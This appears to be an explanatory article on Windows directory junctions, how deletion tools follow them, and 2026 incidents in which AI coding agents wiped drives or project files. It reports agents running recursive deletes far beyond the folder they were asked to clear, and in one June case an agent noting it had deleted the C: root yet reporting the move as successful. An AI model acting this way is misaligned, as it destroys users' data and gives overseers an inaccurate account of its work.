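# How Windows directory junctions led Claude Code to delete 48,000 files in September 2026

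## What a Windows directory junction is

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, had deleted 48,218 files of a working project on a Windows computer in 103 seconds. An agent is an AI model that runs commands and edits files on a computer to carry out a task. The post is no longer on Reddit, and this account relies on press coverage such as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, reports that the agent was deleting an old test copy that contained 614 directory junctions, and that its script reached the original files through them.

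A directory junction is a Windows folder entry that holds no files of its own and redirects to another folder on the same computer. Junctions date back to Windows 2000. Most programs can open a junction, list its contents and save files "in" it as they would with an ordinary folder, which makes junctions useful but also dangerous to delete carelessly.

### How a path leads to a file

A path such as `C:\project\data\prices.csv` is a list of names separated by backslashes. Microsoft's *2.1.5.1 Server Requests an Open of a File*, part of a specification of Windows file-system behaviour, describes the path lookup as a loop. The file system splits the path into these names and starts in the root folder. It searches that folder's entries for the first name, checks that the entry is a folder, moves into it and repeats the search with the next name. The last name identifies the file to open. If a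 name along the way has no match, the lookup fails.

Links to folders interrupt this loop, and on Windows they do so with reparse points. Microsoft's *Reparse Points* defines a reparse point as data attached to a file or folder, with a tag that identifies the kind of data. When the file system opens a file or folder that has a reparse point, it looks for the software component that handles that tag, and the component processes the file or folder as the data directs. If no such component exists, the open fails. Reparse points also have uses other than links. Microsoft's Remote Storage Server used them to move rarely used files to tape while leaving a small stub on the disk. NTFS, the usual Windows file system, and the newer ReFS both support reparse points. The older FAT file system does not, according to the driver developers' edition of Microsoft's *Reparse Points*.

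In a junction, the data is the path of another folder. Suppose a developer keeps a project in `C:\project` and a test copy in `C:\test`, and creates a junction at `C:\test\data` that redirects to `C:\project\data`. A program then opens `C:\test\data\prices.csv`:

1. The file system finds `test` in the root of the drive and `data` inside `test`.
2. The entry `data` carries a reparse point, so the file system stops and returns the stored target instead of a folder.
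3. Windows swaps the target in for the part of the path it has already covered, which gives `C:\project\data\prices.csv`, and begins the lookup again.
4. The new lookup finds `prices.csv` in `C:\project\data` and opens it.

The program receives an ordinary open file and can't detect the redirection without a further query. It can avoid the redirection only by asking to open the reparse point itself, an option that appears in Microsoft's *2.1.5.1.2 Open of an Existing File*. A path can also run through several junctions, and Windows allows up to 63 reparse points on one path, or 31 where they store full paths.

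So `prices.csv` exists once on the disk and has two paths, one inside the test folder and one outside it. An edit or deletion made through either path shows up under both. A script that checked only that each path began with `C:\test\` before deleting it would still delete `C:\test\data\prices.csv`, although the file is stored in `C:\project`. To find out where a file is stored, the script has to resolve the path first and check the result.

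### Junctions, symbolic links, hard links and shortcuts

Windows has four common ways to make one thing reachable from two places, and people mix them up constantly.

| | May point to | Rights needed to create it | In a `dir` listing | In File Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | A folder on any local volume | Write access to the empty folder that becomes the junction | `<JUNCTION>` | Folder with a small arrow |
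| Symbolic link | A file or folder, local or on a network | Administrator rights, or Developer Mode | `<SYMLINK>` for a file, `<SYMLINKD>` for a folder | File or folder with a small arrow |
| Hard link | A file on the same volume | Permission to write the target file's attributes | Ordinary file | Ordinary file, no arrow |
| Shortcut | A file, folder or program, among other things | Permission to save a file | Ordinary file ending in `.lnk` | Icon with a small arrow |

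A hard link is a second name for a file. According to Microsoft's *Hard Links and Junctions*, both names must be on the same volume, meaning one formatted drive or partition. Hard links don't use reparse points, and the second name isn't special. Raymond Chen, a programmer at Microsoft, points out that a regular file is already a hard link.

A junction links one folder to another, which may be on a different local volume. Microsoft's examples allow a junction from `C:\dirx` to `D:\diry`, but not one to a file or a network drive. Microsoft also writes that junctions otherwise "operate identically to hard links", which is too loose. A file with two hard links survives if either name is deleted, but a junction only stores a path, so if someone renames or moves the target folder, the junction no longer points to it. *Hard Links, Soft (Symbolic) Links and Junctions in NTFS* notes that Windows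 does not notify a link when its target changes.

A symbolic link is a file-system entry that redirects to another file or folder. It is the most flexible of the four, and its targets can include remote files, folders and network shares, according to Brink's *Find All Symbolic Links and Junction Points in Windows*. Its stored path can be absolute or relative, according to Microsoft's *CreateSymbolicLinkA function (winbase.h)*. The relative path `..\data`, for example, means "the folder `data` one level up". Junctions have no relative form, since Microsoft's *2.1.2.5 Mount Point Reparse Data Buffer* forbids dot names such as `..` in the stored path. If someone copies or moves a project, a relative symbolic link can go on pointing inside the project at its new location, but a junction that arrives intact still points to the old absolute path.

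Junctions and symbolic links also behave differently across a network. A file server resolves a junction itself, but passes a symbolic link back to the computer that asked for the file. In an example from the reference site Computer Hope, someone who follows a symbolic link to `c:\hope` from another computer opens `c:\hope` on their own computer.

Unlike a junction, a shortcut is a small file that File Explorer reads to open something else. The path lookup described above doesn't follow shortcuts, so a script that deletes a folder full of them doesn't delete the files or folders they point to.

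Junctions are common largely because creating them requires fewer rights than creating symbolic links. Windows has had symbolic links since Windows Vista, but at first only an administrator could create them. Microsoft's *Symlinks in Windows 10!* (2016) announced that any user of a machine could create them once an administrator had switched on Developer Mode. Junctions never required an administrator. Microsoft's *RedirectionGuard* (2025), a post about attacks that misuse junctions, explains that a standard user can create a junction to any folder on the system. The user needs write access to the folder that becomes the junction, and that folder must be empty. The user needs write access to the target only if their program runs in a sandbox, where the operating system restricts which files the program can read or change.

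Permissions still apply when a program deletes files through a junction, so a standard user cannot wipe `C:\Windows\System32` this way. But a developer's test copy and original project usually belong to the same account, so permissions usually don't protect the original files.

A person can tell a junction from a symbolic link in a directory listing. The command `mklink /J link2 folder` creates a junction, `mklink /D link1 folder` creates a symbolic link to a folder, and the listing in demin.ws' *Symbolic links to files and directories in Windows* (2011) labels each by its type. Software also has to check the type, and it's easy to write a check that tests for the wrong thing.

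### Why a check for symbolic links misses junctions

Windows tells reparse points apart by their 32-bit tags. Junctions carry the mount point tag, `0xA0000003`, as do mounted folders, which make a whole volume appear as a folder. Symbolic links carry the tag `0xA000000C`. According to Microsoft's *Reparse Point Tags*, a program checks whether the entry's attributes include the reparse-point flag and, if they do, reads the tag from another field of the same record.

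A script meant to skip links will miss junctions if it checks only for the symbolic link tag, `0xA000000C`. A junction has a different tag and also has the folder attribute, so the script treats it as an ordinary folder and enters it. Checking only for symbolic links is normally enough on Linux and macOS, where they are the usual way to redirect a folder, but it is not enough on Windows.

Testing for the reparse-point flag alone has the opposite fault, because it also catches entries that aren't links. Files that OneDrive manages, for instance, can carry reparse points of their own. The tag itself offers a better test. Microsoft assigns meanings to its highest four bits, and the third of them, the "name surrogate" bit, marks an entry that stands for something else in the system:

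| Tag | Value | Highest four bits | Name surrogate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount point (junctions) | `0xA0000003` | 1010 | Yes |
| Symbolic link | `0xA000000C` | 1010 | Yes |
| Cloud file (OneDrive and similar) | `0x9000001A` | 1001 | No |

A script that checks the name surrogate bit stops at both junctions and symbolic links but still treats a OneDrive folder as a folder. The fourth bit shows whether an entry can have children of its own. It is 0 for junctions, which hold no files themselves. Anything a program saves to a junction is stored in the target folder.

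Microsoft's *Reparse Points and File Operations* warns that reparse points allow behaviour that differs from what most Windows developers may be used to.

### Removing a junction and deleting what lies behind it

Windows can remove a junction without touching the target. The basic system function for removing a folder, `RemoveDirectory`, normally works only on an empty folder, but when given a junction it removes just the link, whether or not the target folder is empty. Symbolic links to files are just as safe to remove, since the ordinary delete function deletes the link and leaves the target, according to Microsoft's *Symbolic Link Effects on File Systems Functions*.

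Junctions are dangerous when a script deletes folders recursively. Windows can't remove an ordinary folder that still has files in it, so a recursive delete first deletes everything inside the folder, including its subfolders. When a script does this to the junction `C:\test\data`, it lists the folder's contents, and Windows resolves the junction and returns the contents of `C:\project\data`. The script then deletes `C:\test\data\prices.csv`, which deletes the original file in `C:\project\data`. The script didn't need to delete any files, because `RemoveDirectory` can remove a junction without emptying it first.

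Experienced programmers make this mistake too. Microsoft describes a Windows service that cleans out its temporary folder with full system rights. If an attacker replaces that folder with a junction to `C:\Windows\System32`, the service follows it and deletes system files. In 2024, Microsoft's security team published 42 vulnerabilities involving redirected paths, and 32 relied on junctions created by an attacker. RedirectionGuard, a Windows 11 countermeasure, stops programs that opt in from following junctions created by users without administrator rights. Microsoft designed it to protect privileged services from attack, and by default it doesn't protect a script that a developer, or a developer's agent, runs on the developer's own files.

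### Why developers create junctions

People most often link folders to save disk space. Microsoft wrote in 2016 that developers often replace duplicate copies of shared files and folders with symbolic links, which take up little space and are much faster to create than copies. Junctions have the same advantages when the shared item is a folder, such as a large data set or the packages of outside code that a project depends on. Because junctions need no special rights, they are the natural substitute where symbolic links are unavailable. Kitware's *CMake "remove_directory" command is inconsistent on Windows*, a bug report about the build tool CMake, presents them as the alternative for that reason.

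People also use junctions to move folders without breaking the programs that rely on them. 2BrightSparks' *NTFS Hard Links, Junctions & Symbolic Links Explained* gives the example of moving a user profile to a different drive and leaving a junction at the old location so that programs can keep using the old path.

Windows does the same thing with its own folders. Chen's *Junction Dysfunction* explains that Windows Vista and Windows 7 came with junctions under the names that system folders had in earlier versions, so that programs with the old paths in their code would still work. A PowerShell listing in *Quickly view all symbolic links, junction points and hard links* shows one in an ordinary user profile, where `Application Data` redirects to `AppData\Roaming`. Trying to list one of these compatibility junctions gives an "Access denied" error, which also stops a recursive delete from going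 through it, but junctions that developers make with `mklink` don't have this block.

To make a test copy of a project, a developer can copy the code, which is small, and add junctions to the folders that are too big to duplicate. The copy then behaves like the whole project but takes up a fraction of the space. Because the junctions lead to the original data, a recursive delete of the copy is safe only if the deletion tool recognises every junction and does not follow it.

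## How deletion tools treated junctions before AI agents

People have been accidentally deleting files through junctions for nearly as long as junctions have existed. *How to create and manipulate NTFS junction points*, a Microsoft support article for Windows 2000, warns users never to delete a junction with Explorer, `del /s`, or any other utility that works down a folder tree, because these tools also affect the target folder and everything below it. Microsoft recommended setting permissions on both the junction and its target to prevent accidents, and offered separate command-line tools for removing junctions.

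In 2006 Adam Aulick complained that hardly any Windows program could tell a link from a regular folder, and that Explorer would delete the target's contents instead of just removing the junction (quoted in Kadel-Garcia, 2006, *NTFS Junction points (symlinks) within the working copy*). Ten years later jpluimers found that some online guides still recommended `del` for removing a junction (jpluimers, 2016, *Windows*). That command deletes everything in the junction and leaves the junction itself in place.

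Programmers have since fixed some tools but not others. Whether deleting the test copy also deletes the original files therefore depends on the command or library used, and sometimes on its version.

### Python fixes one function and leaves another

In the programming language Python, the standard function `shutil.rmtree` deletes a folder and everything in it. Another standard function, `os.walk`, goes through a folder tree and only lists the files and subfolders it finds. Both used to enter junctions, and Python's developers changed only `rmtree`.

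*os.walk always follows Windows junctions* (Holmquist, 2015) reported the `os.walk` problem on Python's bug tracker in February 2015. Holmquist ran the function on a user's local application data folder with `followlinks=False`, which should stop it from following links. That folder contains a compatibility junction, `Application Data`, which redirects back to the folder itself. `os.walk` kept following the junction, producing ever longer paths with `Application Data` repeated in them. The "Access denied" block that normally guards such junctions evidently didn't stop it.

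Eryk Sun, who helps sort Python's bug reports, explained the cause within three hours. `os.walk` called `os.path.islink` to check whether an entry was a link. `islink` relied on `os.lstat`, which marked only symbolic links as links, so it returned `False` for a junction and `os.walk` treated the junction as an ordinary folder.

Holmquist wrote a patch in 2016 and then found that the behaviour might be deliberate. Python's test suite checked that `islink` returned `False` for a junction, under the comment "Junctions are not recognized as links." Holmquist asked whether anyone knew why. By March 2017 the patch was in its fifth version and had come to rely on the name surrogate bit, which covers both junctions and symbolic links, but it went no further. In November 2019 Jim Carroll confirmed the same behaviour on Python 3.8, and the report was still open when Python's developers moved the tracker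 to GitHub in April 2022.

The same gap caused `rmtree` to destroy files. Vidar Fauske discovered it when `rmtree` crashed. Fauske's test folder held two subfolders, `a` and `b`, with a junction inside `b` to `a`. `rmtree` deleted `a` first, then tried to list the junction's contents and stopped with an error because the target was gone. With the names swapped, there was no error. Symbolic links to folders didn't cause the crash, because the check that `rmtree` used to recognise folders returned false for them and true for junctions.

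During work on Firefox 59, standard8 investigated complaints that a Mozilla script had deleted too much while clearing `node_modules`, a folder of third-party JavaScript packages (*Clobbering node_modules on ESLint upgrade removed too much on Windows*). The script used `rmtree`, which had also emptied linked folders. Google's browser project Cobalt (2018) replaced `rmtree` altogether. According to a comment in its code, the standard version on Windows will "follow the symlink and delete the files in the original directory".

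The fix to `rmtree` came out of a wider redesign of how Python handles Windows links. Steve Dower, a Python core developer, summarized the plan on 16 August 2019. `rmtree` would remove a junction instead of deleting its contents, which Dower (2019) called a "net improvement". `shutil.copytree`, which copies whole folders, would continue to follow junctions and duplicate the files behind them.

According to Python's *shutil*, since Python 3.8 `rmtree` on Windows no longer deletes the contents of a junction before removing the junction. A separate bug report on this fault stayed open until June 2021, when Sun (2021), in *shutil.rmtree follows junctions on windows*, agreed that it was out of date. By then, two private helper functions in `shutil` made `rmtree` treat junctions like symbolic links.

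Dower had also planned for Python's folder-listing function, `os.scandir`, to report junctions as links. That would have helped everyone who wrote their own deletion code, but Python 3.8 still didn't report them as links. Sun explained in a 2021 comment on Holmquist's report that if `islink` returns `True`, a program can safely read the link's target and recreate the link as a symbolic link. Junctions don't always behave like symbolic links, for instance across a network, so recreating a junction as a symbolic link could change what it does.

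Sun also distinguished deleting a tree from walking it. A program that deletes a tree should treat junctions as links, but one that only walks it may have good reason to follow them, for example to search every file a user can reach from a folder. `os.walk` has to serve both kinds of program.

Python had no ready-made test for junctions until 22 November 2022, when Machalow (2022) added `os.path.isjunction` in *Add isjunction methods for checking if a path is a junction*. *Add mechanism to check if a path is a junction* had acknowledged that programmers could already write a test using a file's attributes, but argued that a simple method would help them. The new function checks whether an entry has the mount point tag, and always returns `False` on Linux and macOS. The same change gave `os.scandir` entries an `is_junction` method, and `rmtree` switched to it from one of its private helpers.

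| Python version | `shutil.rmtree` on a junction inside the folder | `os.walk` on a junction | Ready-made junction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 3.8 | Deletes the target's contents, then the junction | Enters it | None |
| 3.8 to 3.11 | Removes only the junction | Enters it | None |
| 3.12 and later | Removes only the junction | Enters it | `os.path.isjunction` |

The last entry for `os.walk` is based on code and documentation, because Carroll's test on Python 3.8 is the latest direct test in the tracker. The Python 3.14 edition of Python's *os* states that `os.walk` doesn't enter symbolic links by default. It doesn't mention junctions, and its list of changes to the function includes no fix.

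Python's *Partially fix shutil.rmtree() recursion error on deep trees*, a change that came after `is_junction`, made `rmtree` on Windows use `os.walk` for its search. To do this safely, the developers added a private setting that makes `os.walk` classify symbolic links and junctions as files. `os.walk` then doesn't enter them, and `rmtree` removes them with `os.unlink`, which on a junction deletes only the link. Ordinary calls to `os.walk` don't use that setting.

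### Build tools that emptied the target

Programs that compile and package software delete their old output all the time, and several had the same fault.

The CMake bug report from the previous section describes small experiments from July 2019. Each put a file of "important data" in a folder, linked to that folder and then deleted the link. When CMake's `remove_directory` command ran directly on a junction, it deleted the data. When it ran on a folder containing the junction, it removed the junction and left the data intact, but then stopped with an error. A second run deleted the outer folder successfully. The tests covered CMake 3.12.0 and 3.14.1 through 3.14.4.

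A deletion tool could follow a junction even when set not to follow links. A user of the build tool Gradle reported in *Gradle Delete task follows NTFS junction points when followSymlinks=false* that the `clean` command had deleted everything in a junction's target folder. A respondent replied that, as far as they knew, Gradle didn't support links on Windows at all, and that adding support was not a high priority.

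Apache Ant, an older build tool, had an equivalent option and the same problem. In October 2022, Coene's report *Ant doesn't detect windows junctions as symlinks* described a `build` folder containing a junction to a source folder, `src`. Ant's delete task, with `followsymlinks="false"`, removed `build` and a file in the original `src`. Ant 1.9 did the same, so the problem was not new. Jaikiran Pai, who handled the report, had no Windows machine to test on and had never heard of junctions.

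Atlassian's Bamboo is a server that builds software automatically. *Contents of Junctions are getting removed by the clean working directory feature* records that version 6 deleted the contents of junctions when it cleaned its working folder, but not the contents of symbolic links. Atlassian rated the bug as major.

Java's developers were still changing `Files.walk`, Java's counterpart to `os.walk`, in 2025. Burkhalter (2025), in *BasicFileAttributes.isDirectory and isOther return true for NTFS directory junctions*, compared several file operations on a junction before and after a proposed fix. Only the result of `Files.walk` changed, and only when it was not set to follow links.

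### Windows commands, Git Bash and Node

The Windows command prompt can delete a folder tree safely with `rmdir /s`, which Microsoft's *Rd* describes as deleting a folder with all its subfolders and files. In the CMake report's tests, `rmdir /S /Q` removed the junction and left its target intact, whether the command named the junction itself or a folder that contained it. Cobalt's replacement for `rmtree` falls back on this command when its own code fails on very long file names.

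Later evidence on `del /s` differs from Microsoft's warning for Windows 2000. In *windows del command behavior wrt junction points* (May 2022), Colijn describes needing an installer to delete every copy of one file below a certain folder. `del /f /s /q` didn't enter a junction below that folder, and if there was no other copy, it reported that it couldn't find the file. Colijn considered this a defect because the installer needed to delete the files behind the junction. This report is compatible with jpluimers' warning, which concerns running `del` on the junction itself.

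A second user suggested a command in PowerShell, Microsoft's newer command shell, that listed the files with `Get-ChildItem -Recurse` and passed the list to `Remove-Item` for deletion. It worked, which means it went through the junction. Colijn doesn't give the PowerShell version, but it was probably Windows PowerShell 5.1, which comes with Windows, since Colijn had asked for a solution that ran on a fresh machine.

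Microsoft's own documentation also includes that combination. `Remove-Item -Recurse` had a known fault that could leave some subfolders or files behind, so Microsoft's *Remove-Item* gives an example that lists files with `Get-ChildItem -Recurse` and pipes them into `Remove-Item`. Microsoft fixed the fault in Windows version 1909. The page doesn't cover junctions, so a reader who copies the example won't learn from it that the listing may lead outside the folder.

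*Prevent Get-ChildItem from recursing into symlinks* (jeffbi, 2017) changed PowerShell's `Get-ChildItem` so that it lists symbolic links to folders without entering them. According to Microsoft's *Get-ChildItem*, users since PowerShell 6.0 have had to add `-FollowSymlink` to make the command enter them. It is unclear whether this also applies to junctions. In an example on Microsoft's page, PowerShell 7 lists a junction with the letter for a link, but the page's description of recursion mentions only symbolic links.

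Command names add to the confusion because `rmdir` runs different code in PowerShell than in the command prompt. In PowerShell, `rmdir`, `rd`, `rm` and `del` are all other names for `Remove-Item`. In *rmdir deletes children through junction*, brianlow (2014) posted a log of running `rmdir` in PowerShell on a junction to a folder with one file. PowerShell displayed a warning that the item had children and a prompt to confirm removing them all. The command prompt's `rmdir` would have removed only the link. In *powershell remove junction*, users who answered Mastacheata suggested running the command prompt's version from PowerShell with `cmd /c rmdir`, or fetching the junction with `Get-Item` and calling its `Delete()` method, which removes the junction but not its contents.

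The only evidence of how `rm -rf` treated junctions in Git Bash, the Linux-style shell that comes with Git for Windows, is indirect. R0b0t1 (2021), in *os.walk and other directory traversal does not handle recursive mounts on Windows*, mounted drive `C:` inside itself as `C:\circlemount`. `os.walk` then never finished in the standard Windows version of Python, but the versions from Cygwin and MSYS2, two Linux-style environments for Windows, did not have this problem. Git Bash is based on MSYS2, so its `rm` may also recognise junctions, but R0b0t1 did not test `rm`.

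The behaviour of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, is no clearer. Its developers rewrote `rmSync` in C++. This function is the variant of `fs.rm` that makes a program wait until the deletion is complete. According to a Node.js bug report, how `rmSync` behaves on Windows now depends partly on which C++ library a build uses. Official builds can use it to delete read-only files, but Electron, a framework for desktop apps, uses a different library and can't. Builds might also treat junctions differently, though the report doesn't cover them.

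In the table below, the junction lies inside the folder that the tool processes, unless the row says otherwise.

| Tool | Version | Enters the junction? | Removes the link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rmdir /s`, command prompt | Windows, tested July 2019 | No | Yes |
| `del /s`, command prompt | Windows 2000 | Yes, according to Microsoft's warning | Not established |
| `del /s`, command prompt | Windows, reported May 2022 | No | No |
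| `del` on the junction itself | Windows, reported 2016 | Yes | No |
| `Remove-Item` on the junction itself | Windows PowerShell, 2014 | Yes, after a prompt | Not established |
| `Remove-Item -Recurse` | Windows PowerShell 5.1 | Not established | Not established |
| `Remove-Item -Recurse` | PowerShell 7 | Not established | Not established |
| `Get-ChildItem -Recurse` | Probably Windows PowerShell 5.1 | Yes | No, it only lists |
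| `Get-ChildItem -Recurse` | PowerShell 7 | Not established; doesn't enter symbolic links by default | No, it only lists |
| `rm -rf`, Git Bash | Any | Not established | Not established |
| `fs.rm`, Node.js | Any | Not established | Not established |
| `shutil.rmtree`, Python | Before 3.8 | Yes | Yes, after emptying the target |
| `shutil.rmtree`, Python | 3.8 and later | No | Yes |
| `os.walk`, Python | All, going by code and documentation | Yes | No, it only lists |

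Most of the rows for Windows commands are based on one person's test or report, often without an exact Windows version. They are enough to show that the tools differ, but not reliable enough for choosing a tool to use on an important folder without testing it first.

### Why a hand-written tree walk can lack the library's protection

The fix in Python 3.8 protects programs that call `shutil.rmtree`. It doesn't protect a program that finds the files itself and deletes them one at a time, even on the newest version of Python.

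People have ordinary reasons for writing such programs. Colijn wanted to delete one file name across many folders and keep everything else, which a command for deleting whole folders can't do. The Cobalt developers had to cope with paths too long for the usual Windows functions. Python's own documentation shows how to build a simple version of `rmtree` from `os.walk`, with a warning that the code is dangerous and assumes that there are no symbolic links. Applied to the test copy from the previous section, where `C:\test\data` is a junction to `C:\project\data`, the method looks like this:

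```python
import os

for folder, subfolders, files in os.walk(r"C:\test", topdown=False):
    for filename in files:
        os.remove(os.path.join(folder, filename))
    for subfolder in subfolders:
        os.rmdir(os.path.join(folder, subfolder))
os.rmdir(r"C:\test")
```

With `topdown=False`, `os.walk` returns the deepest folders first, so each folder is empty by the time the script calls `os.rmdir` on it. On the test copy it does the following:

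1. `os.walk` finds `data` in `C:\test`, gets `False` from its check for symbolic links and goes in. Windows returns the contents of `C:\project\data`.
2. The script receives `C:\test\data` as a folder containing `prices.csv`. `os.remove` deletes the file, which is the original.
3. The script moves up to `C:\test` and calls `os.rmdir` on `data`. This removes the junction.
4. The last line removes `C:\test`.

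The script deletes the test copy, as intended, but it also empties `C:\project\data` and shows no error message. If `data` had been a symbolic link, `os.walk` would have listed it without entering it, `os.rmdir` would have removed the link, and `prices.csv` would have survived. The script could therefore pass a test on symbolic links and still delete files through a junction.

Leaving `followlinks` at its safe default doesn't guard against junctions, since the setting only concerns symbolic links. Replacing `os.walk` with `os.scandir` and `is_dir(follow_symlinks=False)` doesn't help either. That check appears to exclude links, but it still returns `True` for a junction. `rmtree` combines it with a second check for junctions, and a programmer who writes only the first check has no protection.

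The easiest way to keep `os.walk` out of a junction is to remove the junction's name from the list of subfolders that `os.walk` returns, but this works only in a top-down walk. The simple deletion script needs a bottom-up walk, in which `os.walk` has already gone through the subfolders by the time the program sees their names.

One solution is to make two passes. On Python 3.12 or later, a first pass from the top can remove the junctions without entering them:

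```python
for folder, subfolders, files in os.walk(r"C:\test"):
    for subfolder in list(subfolders):
        path = os.path.join(folder, subfolder)
        if os.path.isjunction(path):
            os.unlink(path)
            subfolders.remove(subfolder)
```

A second pass from the bottom can then delete what is left. This version doesn't check whether `C:\test` is itself a junction, so the script has to check that first. Cobalt's code checks the starting folder, then goes through the tree from the top, removing links as it finds them and deleting ordinary folders last.

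Even Cobalt's version can miss junctions. It normally detects links with a separate fast module, but if that module fails, the code runs `dir` and searches the listing only for the label `<SYMLINKD>`, which junctions don't have. Yet code in the same file creates junctions whenever it can't create symbolic links.

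## AI agents' recursive deletes on Windows before September 2026

In most of the best-documented deletions by AI agents on Windows before September 2026, the agent set out to delete something small, such as a temporary folder or a cache, but its command reached the top of a drive or the user's home folder instead. Mistakes with quotation marks, variables, path notation and nested shells caused these deletions, which didn't involve junctions. A shell is a program that reads and runs text commands, such as the Windows command prompt, PowerShell or Git Bash.

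### Quotation marks that turned a folder into a drive

On 28 July 2026 an agent in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, had converted some Excel files and was deleting the temporary folder it had used. Within 41 seconds it had emptied most of the D: drive. Aleksey_Nm's *[Windows] Agent Shell* (2026), a bug report on Cursor's forum, gives the command:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect\""
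```

`cmd /c` runs a single command in the command prompt, here the recursive delete `rmdir /s`, and `/q` turns off the request for confirmation. The agent put one pair of quotation marks around the folder's path and another around the whole `rmdir` command, with a backslash before each inner mark to keep the pairs apart. Linux shells and many programming languages read `\"` as a quotation mark that belongs to the text, but PowerShell uses a backtick instead of a backslash for this. *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* (Herter, 2026) explains this difference in its account of a similar deletion.

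Aleksey_Nm doesn't say which shell passed the command to `cmd`. In another forum thread, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, Cursor's staff trace this kind of failure to quoting between PowerShell and the command prompt. If PowerShell reads the string first, it goes through the characters after `cmd /c` like this:

1. The first `"` opens a piece of quoted text.
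2. The text begins with `rmdir /s /q` and a space.
3. The `\` is an ordinary character to PowerShell, so it becomes part of the text.
4. The next `"` closes the text, although the agent meant it to open the path.
5. `d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect\` is now outside the quotation marks and becomes a separate item.
6. The last two marks, `""`, open and close an empty piece of text.

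The command prompt then runs, in effect:

```
rmdir /s /q \ d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect\
```

`rmdir` accepts several folders and starts with the first, which is now a lone backslash. Windows treats a lone backslash as the root of the current drive. The shell was working in a folder on D:, so `rmdir` started at the root of D:. The error messages are consistent with this, because they list paths such as `\Program Files\cursor` and `\System Volume Information`, which begin with a backslash and have no drive letter.

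Aleksey_Nm explained the deletion slightly differently, blaming a backslash at the end of the path and the shell working inside the folder it was trying to delete. But the only backslash at the end of the path in the recorded command is the one the agent added to escape the quotation mark. The shell's location does help explain why the temporary folder survived, since Windows can't remove a folder that a program is using as its working folder. The computer also had a junction from `AppData` to D:, which Aleksey_Nm ruled out as the cause.

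Windows' journal of file changes on the drive recorded about 210,000 deletions in roughly 40 seconds. The journal doesn't identify the program responsible, but the command's start and end times match the deletions. A member of Cursor's staff replied that the command's quoting can make a deletion target the drive root, and that the company already knew of the pattern. This is the best-documented case of the group because it has an exact command, timestamps, error output and the vendor's agreement on the cause, although all the logs come from one user.

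Other reports from 2026 describe the same fault:

- Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) covers a PowerShell script written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The path in its `rmdir` command shrank to a lone backslash. The article relies on a Reddit post.
- *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command* comes from the affected user, who reports recovering the exact command from Cursor's logs but posts only its general form.
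- *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive* gives the full command, which the user recovered from a backup of Cursor's data after reinstalling Windows. The command's output was about 95 KB, mostly "access denied" messages for paths that began at the drive root.

| Date in 2026 | Agent | Task | Drive | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Codex | Write a script to remove Python cache folders | F: | Much of the drive, including project files and Docker data |
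| 13 May | Cursor | Synchronise a repository (the prompt was "sync") | C: | About 250 GB on a production server |
| 15 June | Cursor | Move a project folder to D: | C: | About 200 GB |
| Late June or later | Cursor | Delete one add-on folder of the image program ComfyUI | D: | ComfyUI, games and other files |
| 28 July | Cursor | Convert Excel files | D: | Most files that weren't in use |

In the June case, the agent recognized in its recorded reasoning that `rmdir` had deleted the root of C: by mistake because of a quoting problem, then noted that the move had succeeded. In the July case, the agent took the error messages to mean only that the temporary folder was in use.

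### Codex for Windows and redirected user folders

The largest group of complaints concerns Codex for Windows, and the cause of these losses is much less certain. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, began in early March 2026 with a user who lost more than 370 GB. The user had added one project folder to the app and switched on Full Access, a mode that removes the limits on what the agent can change. Another user asked Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project and lost 700 GB from the C: drive. A third asked it to clean up a project folder and lost documents, music and program settings, but restored everything from a backup in about six hours. Most users who described their settings had used Full Access, but one reported the same kind of loss under the default permissions, after an error message about the sandbox.

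OpenAI's staff asked for commands and logs, escalated the thread, and later wrote that the team was aware of the problem and working on Codex for Windows. They didn't give a cause. The first user couldn't supply logs because the deletion had removed the app's chat history too. The thread is good evidence that many people lost files while Codex was running on Windows, but it contains few commands that could show why.

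A separate report, *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, does include one. Codex was supposed to delete a small test folder called `qa,comma` and ran this command through PowerShell:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"qa,comma\""
```

The quotation marks are arranged exactly as in the Cursor cases. The command ran for about 14 seconds before it timed out, and by then the project folder was almost empty. The user suspected that `rmdir` had received `.`, the current folder. If PowerShell handled the string as described above, `rmdir` received `\` and started at the root of E:. The user doesn't mention whether files elsewhere on E: survived, which would help to show which explanation is right. OpenAI's reply linked this report to similar ones in another thread but didn't confirm that quoting was the cause in any of them.

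Two of the Codex users had moved their personal folders to another drive, so Codex may have reached those folders through a link. One of them, in the *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* thread, had "mapped" Downloads, Documents and Videos from C: to D: and lost about 240 GB, much of it from `D:\Downloads`. The user doesn't say whether the mapping used junctions or the Windows setting for changing a folder's location. Codex was also moving source code to D: at the time, so it could have deleted `D:\Downloads` directly. It also deleted files outside the redirected folders.

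The other user kept Downloads in a folder on D: and could no longer open it normally after using Codex (*Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*). That user also saw the agent go up one level from a folder called `00_DRAFTS` and delete every folder whose name began with 0, which looks more like the result of a badly chosen name pattern than of a link. Neither user posted the commands. Both users had redirected folders, but nothing shows that these contributed to the data loss.

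Claude Code had, however, deleted files through junctions before. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lists a GitHub report in which Claude Code was removing extra working copies of a project that used pnpm, a JavaScript package manager. It followed junctions out of the copies and permanently deleted the user's Windows profile folders. The paper's collection of reports ends in March 2026, so the hazard was publicly documented about six months before the September deletion.

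### Variables and paths that led to the home folder

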